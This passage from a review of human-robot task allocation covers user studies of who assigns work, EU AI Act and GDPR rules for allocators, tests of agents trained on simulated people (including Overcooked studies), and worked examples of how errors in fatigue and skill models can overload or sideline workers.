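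An online experiment asked 151 people to imagine making lollipops with a robot, in eight steps. The robot, the management or the participant divided the steps, and everyone then read that the day's output was 10,000 lollipops. People who divided the steps themselves were more satisfied with the process, the division of tasks and even the identical output. It made no difference whether the robot or the management had imposed the plan. But the imposed plans gave people four steps, while those who chose kept about 3.5 on average, so some of their satisfaction may have come from having less to do. The experiment also measured reactions to imagined work only.

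### A robot that can lead or follow

Control need not belong to one side for a whole shift. In *Task Selection and Planning in Human-Robot Collaborative Processes*, Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues describe a planner for one person and one robot, either of whom can pick a task or assign one to the other. The robot estimates the probability that the person prefers to follow, p_f, and the probability that the person makes an error, p_e. Leaving out one further penalty on the robot's side, the costs of a task are

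person: p_f × t_h + (1 − p_f) × c_f

robot: t_r + p_e × c_e

where t_h and t_r are the times the person and the robot need. The penalty c_f applies to giving orders to somebody who would rather lead, and c_e to leaving an error-prone person without instructions. The planner minimises the larger of the two partners' total costs and then schedules the tasks.

Suppose one task remains, and it would take the person 20 seconds and the robot 40, with c_f = 60, c_e = 50 and p_e = 0.1. The robot's cost is 45. If the person probably likes to follow (p_f = 0.8), the person's cost is 28, so the robot assigns them the task. If the person probably likes to lead (p_f = 0.2), their cost is 52, so the robot does the task itself. The robot follows this preference only while the person's work is accurate enough. If the same person gets half the tasks wrong, the robot's cost rises to 65, so it assigns them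 the task.

The group first tested this planner in simulation. Then, in *Adapting to Human Preferences to Lead or Follow in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Noormohammadi-Asl, 2023), an experimenter acted out different kinds of partner for a real robot, which responded appropriately. *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues, 2024) later reported the user study, which analysed data from 48 people, nearly all of them students, after excluding ten others because of software bugs, robot malfunctions and similar problems.

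Participants had 45 seconds to memorise a pattern of coloured blocks. They then got an incomplete copy and had to rebuild the pattern, once alone and three times with the robot. The experimenters falsely told them that each misplaced block would cost a dollar. Both partners could assign, refuse and cancel tasks, but the experimenters deliberately made refusing awkward for the person, who had to accept the task on a tablet and then enter a return.

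In interviews afterwards, 37 of the 48 participants leaned towards leading, although 20 of these had only a slight preference and saw the work as a joint effort. Seven leaned towards following. On the hardest of the three shared patterns, people picked fewer blocks for themselves and left more of the decisions to the robot. Some said they would have given the robot more work if the job had been longer or the blocks further apart, even if that slowed the work down.

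Participants rated mental demand, effort and frustration lower with the robot than alone, while physical demand did not change significantly. Working alone, 28 people made at least one mistake, compared with 12, 9 and 3 on the three patterns shared with the robot. But everyone worked alone first, so practice could account for some of these improvements. The robot also corrected people's errors, which would help however the tasks were divided. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues did not include a robot that always led or always followed, so the study can't show that adapting to the person's preference improved anything. Most participants did want to lead, even as their trust in the robot grew.

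### Clear and fair assignments

People may care about more than who decides the allocation. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (Habibian and Losey, 2022) studies robots that choose the whole allocation but can't order anyone to join in. A person sits near two robot arms that are clearing three tennis balls from a table, and has to work out from the arms' movements which ball is left for them. The robots look for a legible allocation, meaning one that is easy to infer from their movements.

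They calculate this with Bayes' rule, assuming that people expect each arm to move efficiently towards its target. Suppose the first movements give a probability of 0.45 to each of two allocations that differ only in which arm takes which outer ball, and 0.10 to all the others combined. An onlooker can't tell which arm will take which ball, but the participant can be 90% sure that the middle ball is theirs. Participants only need to know their own job, so the robots add up the probabilities of all allocations that give them the same one.

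Fifty people watched videos of simulated teams and chose which they would rather join. In a game where agents move to targets, they picked the legible team over the fastest one 111 times out of 150. Eleven others then worked with real robot arms. They identified their ball more often with the legible team, though no faster, and preferred to continue with it. Habibian and Losey had deliberately picked fast allocations that were hard to read, so the results probably overstate how much people would prefer a legible team to one using an ordinary efficient planner.

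The fairness results depend on the measure of fairness. Another fifty people watched teams that were either only legible or both legible and fair. They chose the fair team 77% of the time when fairness meant an equal number of subtasks, but only 47% of the time when it meant equal distances travelled. The eleven people who worked with the arms preferred the fair team under both definitions (p < 0.001). But on the fair team they had to fetch the nearest ball instead of the farthest, or one ball instead of two, so they may have wanted less work rather than fairness. A test in which the fair share was the larger one could separate these motives.

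### What choosing costs

People know things about themselves that sensors miss, but they can also misjudge themselves. In sleep-restriction experiments, people limited to six hours a night for two weeks kept getting worse at tests of attention, while their ratings of sleepiness rose little after the first days. The camera-monitoring experiment of Jo and colleagues is weak evidence of this too, since dividing the views based on sensor data worked somewhat better than dividing them based on operators' own ratings.

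Choice can also lead people to overload themselves. In the Lego experiment, participants gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot had given them. Gombolay and colleagues connect this with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take and overestimate how long other people's will. When a human partner replaced the robot and participants chose only their own tasks, they took about 11% less work than the scheduler would have given them. They may have trusted a person more than a machine to do a fair share. A production-line worker with little trust in the robots could therefore end up more tired under free choice than under an allocator that limits fatigue.

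People also don't always choose what they say they want. Schmidbauer and colleagues describe a study in which some of the 12 participants said they would rather give the robot tasks with many measurements, but then gave it the task with the fewest. An allocator that relied on a questionnaire would have served these people badly.

The evidence that free choice slows a team is mixed. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues cite a warehouse experiment in which order picking was more productive when the person led and more accurate when the robot did. They also cite a claim by 6 River Systems that workers who set their own pace are slower, but the company makes warehouse robots that set the pace, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Choosing also takes effort. Five minutes of planning for a ten-minute assembly, as in the Lego experiment, would be too long on a real line, although choosing the next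 job from a short list takes seconds.

### Refusals, limits and learned preferences

Several participants in the Lego experiment suggested a compromise, in which the robot assigns tasks and people can override it when they are bored or overwhelmed. A laboratory experiment with 87 people tested a similar arrangement. Participants made goods with a robot while a support system either fixed the allocation, proposed one they could revise, or left the allocation to them. Full choice gave them the strongest sense of autonomy but took the most mental effort. Satisfaction appeared lowest when they had no influence. When the system took part in the decision, satisfaction depended on how much they trusted it. A proposal that workers can change is a reasonable default because it spares them most of the planning and still lets them use what they know.

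The allocator can also learn from refusals. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe a system in which workers negotiate tasks through an augmented-reality display, and each refusal raises the cost of giving that person the same task again. Suppose a heavy job costs 10 for the worker and 15 for a robot, and every refusal adds 2 to the worker's cost. After three refusals, the worker's cost is 16, so the job goes to the robot.

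This is simple, but it doesn't distinguish between reasons for refusing. A worker who refuses to lift three times on a day with a bad back would look like someone who always dislikes lifting, unless the added penalty fades with time. If the only alternative is another person, more of the heavy work also goes to whoever objects least, perhaps often the newest member of the team. A separate limit on each person's share of heavy work would prevent that.

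Workers can state a reason instead. In another system that Lagomarsino and colleagues describe, a person might say "I have a headache", and a language model raises the penalty for assigning them any task likely to make it worse. This works from the first assignment, so the worker doesn't have to refuse a series of tasks first. But the model can only estimate which tasks aggravate a headache, and the worker has to disclose a health problem to the employer's machine.

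Workers who set their own fatigue limit don't have to give a reason for it. PF-CD3Q, Xue and colleagues' method, already accepts a new limit without retraining, though it kept to low limits less reliably. If workers could lower their limit but not raise it above a safe maximum, they would still be protected if they misjudged their fatigue, though output could fall. The allocator would still do the planning. The arrangement would work only if asking for a lower limit had no effect on pay or promotion, and software can't guarantee that.

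### What European law requires

European Union law gives workers no general right to choose their tasks, but it regulates programs that assign them. Annex III of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, lists employment systems as high-risk if they are intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". On a real line, this would cover PF-CD3Q, which relies on estimates of how fast each worker tires and recovers, and a system that used individual workers' learning curves, as Liu and colleagues do. It would also cover an allocator that learns from refusals, since a refusal is individual behaviour. A program that uses only the queue and who is free would probably fall outside the category, as would a simulator built solely for research.

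The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. EU data-protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's health or performance at work as profiling, so an allocator that estimates each worker's fatigue could hardly use the exemption.

Most of the technical duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. It must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and ensure suitable accuracy. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect. This requirement is sensible because a wrong model can harm some workers more than others. A developer who trained a policy only on simulated workers might struggle to show that the data meets it.

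An employer who uses such a system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor its operation and normally keep its logs for at least six months. The employer must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing it, and put trained people in charge of oversight, with the authority to disregard or reverse an assignment. Those people may be supervisors, so the Act doesn't guarantee that the worker can refuse. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026, but the digital omnibus, a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027.

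Since February 2025, the Act has banned inferring workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals distinguish emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, so the ban does not cover fatigue estimates. It is less clear whether the ban covers the robot of Yusuf and colleagues, which infers motivation and aggression from body movement. The safety exception might apply when the robot keeps its distance from an angry worker, but it would not apply when the robot encourages an unmotivated one.

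The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to monitoring workers' bodies. Heart-rate or muscle recordings that reveal information about a person's health are a special category of data, which an employer may process only under specific exceptions. One exception is consent, but the EU's data-protection authorities concluded in a joint opinion in 2017 that employees can hardly ever give it freely for health tracking by an employer. Other exceptions cover employment-law duties and occupational medicine, and both require safeguards. The employer must also collect no more data than the purpose requires, and assess the effects in advance if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to workers' rights. Limits set by workers have an advantage under these rules, because the allocator can store "no heavy lifting this morning" without a heart rate or a diagnosis.

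## Do policies trained on simulated people work with real people?

Training on simulated people makes sense only if a policy that does well with them also does well with real people. Researchers have tested this in three ways, which differ greatly in what they can show.

### Three kinds of test

The easiest test is to run the trained policy in the simulator it was trained in, with new random workers and tasks. A policy that fails this test has not learned what it was trained to do. But success, as in the first test of Jo and colleagues' camera-sharing policy, is not evidence that the human performance model is accurate. If real workers need twice as long to recover as simulated ones, a policy that gives them half the rest they need will still score well in the simulator, no matter how many new runs are added.

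Testing in a different simulator can expose such a mistake, unless that simulator contains it too. The mildest test changes a few of the simulated person's parameters. A harder one uses a simulated person built separately, often by behaviour cloning, which trains a program to predict what recorded people did in each situation. In *BCR-DRL*, Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024) paired their agent with cloned players of a cooking game and scored about 20% higher than earlier methods. They argue that the agent stays robust as long as people behave consistently between training and testing, but real people may not.

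Real participants also do things that no designer thought to model, such as forgetting a tool or standing in the robot's way to see what happens. But tests with them are small and costly, and a good score doesn't show that the training was worth the effort without a comparison to a simpler policy. A twenty-minute session also can't show how a policy performs with someone seven hours into a shift.

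The table sorts the main allocation systems that learned on simulated people by the strongest test each has had.

| Strongest test | Systems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of the same simulator | AtRL, AeHRL, ATA-HRL, HybridNet, CommHG, PF-CD3Q, Urrea's system | Mostly beat their baselines |
| Simulated people with changed parameters | The maze agent of Lin and colleagues | Kept its lead, which grew when the person chose less rationally |
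| Real participants | The camera-sharing system of Jo and colleagues (16 pairs) | No clear gain over a division that the pairs agreed themselves |
| Real participants | The assembly planner of You, Ji and Wei (4 people) | Steadier task times than another version of the same planner |

Most of the systems are in the first row. Xue and colleagues gave PF-CD3Q noisier fatigue readings, and Yuan and colleagues gave CommHG less reliable messages, but both still used the same equations to simulate people. Neither test with participants compared the learned policy with a simple rule that used the same information. The allocation studies therefore don't establish whether these policies work with real people, and the closest controlled evidence comes from a video game.

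### Learning to cook with strangers

The game is Overcooked, the soup-cooking game that Hong and colleagues also used. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the research version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In it, each soup needs three onions and 20 time steps of cooking, and earns 20 points. Nobody assigns the jobs, so each player must work out what is left to do from the other's movements. The five standard kitchens pose different problems. In one, the players share a narrow loop and block each other if they walk in opposite directions. In another, a counter separates them, so one must pass ingredients to the other.

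Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why it may fail in cooperation. In a competitive game, a program picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it picks a move worth 8 if its partner gives the best reply, but the partner gives a different one and both get 1. Unlike an opponent's mistakes, a partner's mistakes hurt the program, especially if it did not expect them.

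To test whether a model of people would help, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used behavior cloning to train two simulated players, each on a separate half of the recordings. They trained an agent by PPO with one simulated player as its partner and used the other in place of a real person in the tests. Two other agents trained without human data, one by self-play and one in a population of three agents that learned together. Both did very well with partners like themselves but far worse with the simulated player used in the tests. The agent trained on human data did clearly better than either of them with that player.

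Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each person with only one of the three agents. The agent trained on human data scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead was statistically significant over the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01), but smaller than in simulation.

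The lead over self-play depends partly on which games count. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, many because participants were watching the agent or getting in its way instead of cooking. With these games included, the lead is just short of significance (p = .06). Workers may well test a new robot in the same way, so the full data are arguably the better guide.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the lead shrank with real people because people adapt to an inflexible partner, which the cloned player can't do. In one kitchen, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, and people learned to keep out of its way. The lead may also have shrunk because Carroll and colleagues improved the agents' training settings after the experiment and updated only the simulation results, so the two sets of figures come from slightly different agents.

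### Variety instead of human data

Training may not require recordings of people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent with all 96 as partners, a method they call fictitious co-play. Agents that train separately develop different habits, such as which way to walk round a counter, and the earlier versions stand in for less skilled partners.

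The new agent did much better when it had practised with less skilled partners as well as fully trained ones. With a cloned human player, its team made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 if the agent had practised only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the team made 8.6 deliveries, compared with 1.0. The number of agents used for practice mattered less. With the cloned player, the team made 8.4 deliveries after the agent practised with versions of only 4 agents, and 10.8 after it practised with versions of 128.

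In the main experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent made more deliveries than teams with any of the other three agents, one of which had trained with a cloned human player (p < .001 for each). People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though only narrowly over the one trained with the clone (p = .047). One likely reason for its success is that people often stand still. Partners in self-play training rarely do, but fictitious co-play also includes untrained partners, which often stand still.

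The experiment shows that simulated partners don't have to resemble people closely, as long as they create enough of the situations that people create. It isn't decisive evidence against training on human data, though. The cloned training partner had learned from about 6,000 recorded steps per kitchen, roughly a third of what Carroll and colleagues used, and a better clone might have trained a better agent.

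All 96 partners still trained to maximise the same reward, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent trained with fictitious co-play still added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless. An allocator trained only with simulated workers who maximise output would be just as unprepared for somebody who avoids lifting to protect a bad knee.

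### More kitchens

Carroll and colleagues (2019) also suggested that self-play agents might fail because they have seen too few situations, whether or not they have met people. Later work supports this. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) widened the range of situations that agents met in training, which almost closed the gap between an agent's score with itself and its score with separately trained agents. They conclude that the original Overcooked game is a poor measure of coordination with new partners.

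In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens and trained a single agent in them by self-play for three billion steps. When paired with real people, it outscored agents trained with varied partners in one kitchen, although it had trained only with itself. Practice in many kitchens apparently kept it from learning habits that work only in one.

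The newest study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), combines both kinds of variety. Zhang, Liang and colleagues first trained several self-play agents in generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with these partners and earlier versions of them, again in generated kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires some expectation of what the partner will do. Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two of the standard kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than all five, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the others had trained only there.

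Zhang and colleagues also found a limit to training on many kitchens alone. They tested a simpler game in which two agents had to meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goals' positions were new, the method of Jha and colleagues earned only about half as much reward as Zhang and colleagues' method.

Their agent's memory contained a rough estimate of its partner's skill. A simple classifier given that memory could identify better than chance whether the partner came from early, middle or late in training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. With real people, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported. An allocator needs to estimate fatigue in a similar way, though fatigue shows much more slowly than skill in a game.

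### How good is good enough?

Most of these experiments only compare trained agents with one another, so the best agent may still be mediocre. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) also compared its agents with an expert human partner. In one kitchen, 25 people played with four agents, and only one agent led to a higher average score than the expert did (p = .045). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which trained agents with varied and deliberately imperfect partners, reports that human-agent teams generally scored lower than teams of two agents. It attributes this to differences in its 40 participants' experience with Overcooked.

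*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Munje and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder standard by comparing trained agents with scripted programs. In one of its kitchens, players can cook separately or exchange ingredients to make more valuable mixed soups. Two scripted programs that cooked separately scored 306, and two that exchanged ingredients scored 408. An agent trained by fictitious co-play scored only 295 with its simulated training partner. Paleja and colleagues suspect that practice with random partners teaches an agent to do everything itself. If so, the untrained partners that made the agent of Strouse and colleagues robust may also have made it less cooperative.

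Fifty people, in five groups of ten, then played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In the kitchen with mixed soups, no group came close to 408, the score reached by two programs following the same script. People's slower or less consistent play may explain part of the shortfall, but the trained agent had already scored well below 408 before any person played with it.

The experiment also tested whether people work better with an agent they can understand. Four groups worked with an agent whose policy was a small decision tree. Showing people the tree between rounds gave no measurable benefit. In the kitchen with mixed soups, people who could also edit the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it (p < .05), and they improved from round to round. The fifth group worked with the fictitious co-play agent, a neural network they could not inspect. It did about as well as the editable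 tree in the mixed-soup kitchen and significantly better in the other kitchen. The trees were at a disadvantage because they had scored only 171 in simulation, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people would work with an equally good agent that they could read.

### From a kitchen to a factory

Overcooked works the same way in training and in the test, so researchers can study the effect of a new partner by itself. On a production line, the task times, sensors and robots would also differ from the simulation. In the standard game, both players can see the whole kitchen, and the main unknowns are the partner's skill and intentions. Players don't get tired or hurt, and a game lasts a few minutes at most.

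Overcooked players also choose their own jobs, whereas an allocator assigns jobs to workers. Workers could be easier to predict than players because they mostly accept or refuse an assignment, but Overcooked has no assignments, so it can't test this. Failures in Overcooked probably carry over to factories better than successes do. An agent that can't cope with an unfamiliar partner in a small, visible kitchen is unlikely to cope on a factory floor, but an agent can succeed in the kitchen without facing most of the difficulties of allocation.

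Who does what can also change without affecting the team's score. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people with an AI partner tended to deliver the finished dishes rather than put onions in the pot, with no observable change in the team's performance. This is harmless in a game, but if delivering meant carrying heavy trays across a hall, counting only dishes would not show the extra strain on the person.

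### Planning for people who make mistakes

The evidence from human-robot tasks is thinner. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) tested how much variety a robot's model of a person should include. In the task, a person and a robot must repair two broken devices on a grid of twelve cells. The person must first fetch a component, and then both must be at the device and repair it at the same moment. The robot must also maintain a third device on its own, and it doesn't know which broken device the person wants to repair first.

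The model of the person uses no recordings of people. The program first calculates how good each action would be if the person could also control the robot. The simulated person then chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the value of the action and T sets how erratic the person is. Given two actions whose values differ by 0.5, the person picks the better one 84% of the time with T = 0.3 and 73% of the time with T = 0.5. With T = 0, the person picks only the best actions. The program includes this simulated person in a POMDP and solves the POMDP with a standard planner, without deep reinforcement learning.

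Ten people then played the task as a computer game, controlling the human character with a keyboard. Each person played eight rounds with each of three robot policies and had 30 time steps per round to finish. The table compares their success with that of simulated people, who behaved erratically (T = 0.5) in every test.

| Human behaviour the robot planned for | Success with simulated people | Success with real people | People who preferred it |
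|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best actions (T = 0) | 14% | 16% | 0 |
| Some variety (T = 0.3) | 79% | 81% | 6 |
| More variety (T = 0.5) | 87% | 75% | 4 |

The policy for a perfect person failed because people often forgot to fetch the component and had to go back for it. The robot had no plan for a person who walked away from the device, so it got stuck repeating itself. The other two policies usually recovered when people forgot the component, although nobody had programmed them to expect this.

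The simulation correctly predicted that the policy for a perfect person would do much worse than the other two, but it ranked those two in the opposite order from the tests with real people. The T = 0.5 policy had an advantage in simulation because the simulated people were exactly as erratic as the people it was designed for, and it lost that advantage with real people. However, the difference between 81% and 75% is only about 5 rounds out of 80, so chance could easily explain it. Planning for more erratic people also takes more computing time. For twelve cells and one person, the policy for a perfect person took less than two minutes to compute, the T = 0.3 policy took 38 minutes and the T = 0.5 policy took an hour and 48 minutes.

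### Withholding work from a busy pilot

In *POMDP-Based Adaptive Interaction* (Singh, Roy and Chanel, 2022), the policy decides which tasks reach a person piloting an aircraft in a flight simulator. A team of drones sends the pilot requests, such as to check whether a picture shows a human being or to set a radio channel. Every six seconds, the policy can hold back picture requests, radio requests, both or neither. It should hold them back when the pilot is overloaded, but it can't observe workload directly and has to infer it from heart rate and heart-rate variability.

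The heart signals are weak evidence of workload. A classifier recognises low workload 64% of the time and high workload 66% of the time. If both are equally likely at first, one reading of "high" raises the probability of high workload to 64%, and three in a row raise it to 86%. The POMDP combines these readings with the pilot's current performance. Singh, Roy and Chanel used the records of 14 earlier participants to estimate how performance changes, and computed the policy with the same type of planner as in the repair task.

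Thirteen new participants, who did not need flying experience, each flew one mission with the policy and one in which every request reached them immediately. With the policy, they reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, and they kept to their course better. Their overall performance, which also included the drones' requests, did not improve significantly. Neither heart rate nor its variability differed significantly between the missions, so the evidence for a lower workload comes mainly from the participants' own reports.

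The lower ratings are not surprising, because a policy that holds back requests leaves people with less to do. Singh, Roy and Chanel assumed that the drones could manage without the pilot's help, but did not measure how well they would. They also did not test a policy that held back as many requests at random, which would have shown whether the workload estimate was useful. The policy also had an advantage it would lack on a real mission, because the experiment changed the difficulty every five minutes and the model's probability that workload would change came from that schedule.

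These policies were computed by planning algorithms, and the one that Angelotti and colleagues tested with 26 people was based on records. The studies show that a policy computed for a model of people can work with real people, but none of them tests a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning on simulated workers.

### What companies disclose

None of the systems in the first table has a published record of regular use in a factory or warehouse. Companies that sell or run warehouse robots disclose much less than researchers do about how their software assigns work. Amazon is a partial exception. In July 2025 it announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the movements of its warehouse robots, and claimed it would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. Amazon's researchers trained DeepFleet on records of robots moving through the company's warehouses, so it belongs with the methods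 that learn from records. It directs robots, not workers.

There appears to be no well-documented case of a deployed allocator that learned its policy on simulated workers, though one could exist without outsiders knowing. A vendor's claim that its software "uses AI" to assign picking tasks could equally describe a policy learned from old logs or an optimiser with a few fitted parameters. Claims of higher productivity are no more informative unless the vendor says what the software replaced, because a warehouse that introduces robots, new shelving and new software together may well become faster even if its allocation policy is poor. The documentation that the EU's AI Act will require is mainly for regulators, so the public may still not learn whether such an allocator is in use.

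## What happens when the model of human performance is wrong

Any model of a worker will be wrong to some extent, and the harm depends on the kind and size of the error. A parameter error is a wrong number in an equation of the right form, such as a rate of tiring that is too low. An equation error is a fault in the form itself, such as a fatigue equation with no term for lost sleep. An allocator can correct a parameter error during a shift if it receives suitable evidence, but changing the numbers can't fully fix an equation error. Simulation studies mostly test parameter errors, which are easier to handle. For example, Xue and colleagues gave PF-CD3Q the right equation with wrong starting rates.

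### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

Suppose a policy must keep a worker's fatigue below 0.60 and assumes that λ is 0.10 per unit of work. Under the fatigue equation described earlier, a rested worker's fatigue after n units is

F = 1 − e^(−λn)

The policy assigns nine units because it predicts they will bring fatigue to 0.593, which is below the limit. If the worker's true λ is 0.15, fatigue reaches 0.593 after six units, passes the limit during the seventh, and ends at 0.74. If the true λ is 0.07, fatigue reaches only 0.47 after nine units, and the worker could have done thirteen. Underestimating λ endangers the worker, while overestimating it wastes capacity, so a measure of average error that treats the two alike is a poor guide to safety.

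Recovery provides an example of an equation error. Suppose a worker starts a break with a fatigue of 0.60. Half of it fades, halving every ten minutes, and the other half lasts until the worker has slept. After ten minutes, fatigue is 0.45. A model with a single recovery rate fits this drop exactly if the rate is 0.029 per minute, but it then predicts 0.19 after forty minutes, when fatigue is actually 0.32. Seven more units at λ = 0.10 would keep fatigue within the limit if it started at 0.19, but from 0.32 they raise it to 0.66, which is over the limit. Refitting the rate to the forty-minute value would make the predictions for the first ten minutes wrong.

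Skill models can have similar gaps. The learning curve that Altundas and colleagues use depends only on how often a person has done a task. In the earlier example, a novice needs 50 minutes for the first attempt and 24 for the fifth. If the worker lost half of that practice over several months away from the job, the next attempt would take 31 minutes, but the curve would still give 24 because the count of attempts never falls. This matters most when a robot normally does the job and the worker takes over if it breaks down, because giving the job to the robot lets the worker's skill decline.

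An error in one equation can also make the predictions of another inaccurate. Even when Xue and colleagues used the true rates of tiring and recovery, predicted fatigue differed noticeably from actual fatigue, partly because the assumed task times left out walking and waiting.

### How small errors grow

Training makes errors in a simulator more harmful because it favours assignments that score too high there. Suppose a simulator leaves out the two minutes a worker needs to switch jobs. A plan that keeps each worker on one job makes 20 pieces an hour in the simulator and on the line. Training would favour a plan that moves each worker between heavy and light jobs twelve times an hour, because it makes 23 in the simulator. On the line, the switches take up 24 minutes of every hour, and output falls to about 14.

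If workers rarely switched jobs in the past, the simulator would have looked accurate when checked against the factory's records. Because the simulator makes the same error every time, more training would not help either. It would only make the policy better at finding plans that benefit from the two minutes the simulator leaves out.

A correct model can also become wrong when people react to the allocator's decisions. In the earlier example of a possibly tired worker, one error raised the probability of "tired" from 0.30 to 0.63. Suppose workers notice that an error brings an easier job, and fresh workers start making errors three times in ten instead of one in ten. The correct probability after an error is then only 0.36, but the allocator still calculates 0.63. The workers may have a good reason, such as pain that the model leaves out, but errors are still a much weaker sign of fatigue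 than before, and records from before the change can't show this.

### Errors that hide their own evidence

Suppose a worker succeeds at a task 85% of the time, the allocator estimates 70%, and a robot succeeds 75% of the time. A policy that picks the higher expected success rate gives every task to the robot, and the team loses an average of one success in every ten tasks. The records don't reveal the mistake, because the robot succeeds as often as expected and the worker is never tried. If the estimate is too high instead, the worker gets the tasks, fails more often than predicted, and the estimate comes down. An allocator that learns only from assigned work therefore tends to correct its overestimates but not its underestimates.

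A little bad luck can create such an underestimate. Suppose the allocator starts every new worker at 80% and gives this starting figure the weight of five earlier tasks. A failure on the first task lowers the estimate to 67%, and a success followed by a failure lowers it to 71%. In either case, the estimate falls below the robot's success rate and the allocator stops assigning tasks to the worker. A worker whose true success rate is 85% has a 28% chance of failing at least one of the first two tasks.

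*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) describes an error of this kind in simulated driving. A robot car had to get round two trucks, ideally by merging into the left lane in front of a simulated human driver, who would make room. One version of the robot predicted the driver's behaviour with a neural network first trained on data from a person driving alone. The network did not predict that the driver would make room, so the robot waited for the driver to pass. Retraining the network on the robot's own journeys made no difference, because none of them included a merge in front of the driver. The network improved only when the researchers added journeys in which the robot followed the best policy for how the driver actually behaved, which nobody would know in advance on a real road.

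Refusals can have a similar effect. In a simulated test in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a person turned down a robot's first request for help but would have agreed to the second. After the refusal, the estimated probability that the person would help fell to 0.25, and the plan soon moved all but two of the steps to the robot. In another example, two refusals lowered the estimate to 0.05. But the robot couldn't use scissors, so it explained this and asked again. The person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. If a robot can do every job itself, the person doesn't get this chance to raise the estimate.

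An underestimate can become accurate because the worker loses practice. Suppose the allocator estimates a worker's success rate at 70% when it is actually 85%, and therefore stops assigning them the task. If the worker's rate falls to 70% over several months without practice, a later test will match the estimate, even though the allocation caused the decline.

### Unequal effects on workers

A model of the average worker can be wrong for everybody on the team. Suppose half the workers have a fatigue rate λ of 0.05, the other half have a λ of 0.15, and the policy uses the average, 0.10. After nine units of work, the team's average fatigue is 0.55, which is below the limit of 0.60, but half the workers are at 0.36 and the other half are over the limit at 0.74.

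Individual estimates avoid this problem only if they are accurate. In the next example, three equally fit workers all have a true λ of 0.10, but the allocator uses the correct value only for the first. It divides 22 units of work to equalize the workers' predicted fatigue.

| Worker | λ in the model | Units assigned | Predicted fatigue | True fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
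| B | 0.05 | 12 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.15 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The split is perfectly fair according to the allocator's own figures, but B actually does three times as much as C and is well over the limit. C has an easier day but gets less practice, and would earn less if pay depended on output. If B complains, a supervisor who trusts the display will see no reason to intervene.

A model of human performance fitted to a group is usually least accurate for the people who differ most from that group, such as the few unusual newcomers in the simulated test by Liu and colleagues, or someone returning from an injury when the data covers only healthy people. An evaluation of an allocator should therefore report error and workload for the worst-affected people as well as the averages.

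### What the simulation lemma guarantees

A mathematical result called the simulation lemma limits how much a wrong model can distort the value of a policy. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002. It compares the policy's true value, V, with its value in the model, V̂:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward, and γ is the discount factor. The transition error, ε_T, is an L1 error, the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of each next state, taken at the state where this sum is largest. For example, if a job leaves a worker tired 35% of the time and the model's estimate is 30%, the probabilities of "tired" and "not tired" are each off by 0.05, so the L1 error is 0.1.

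Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model has the rewards exactly right, and γ is 0.95. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. With an L1 error of 0.1, the lemma gives

0.95 × 0.1 / (2 × 0.05²) = 19

The model could be wrong by 19 out of a maximum of 20, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. With γ at 0.5, the same error gives a bound of 0.1 out of a maximum of 2. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and fatigue and skill make long horizons hard to avoid in task allocation.

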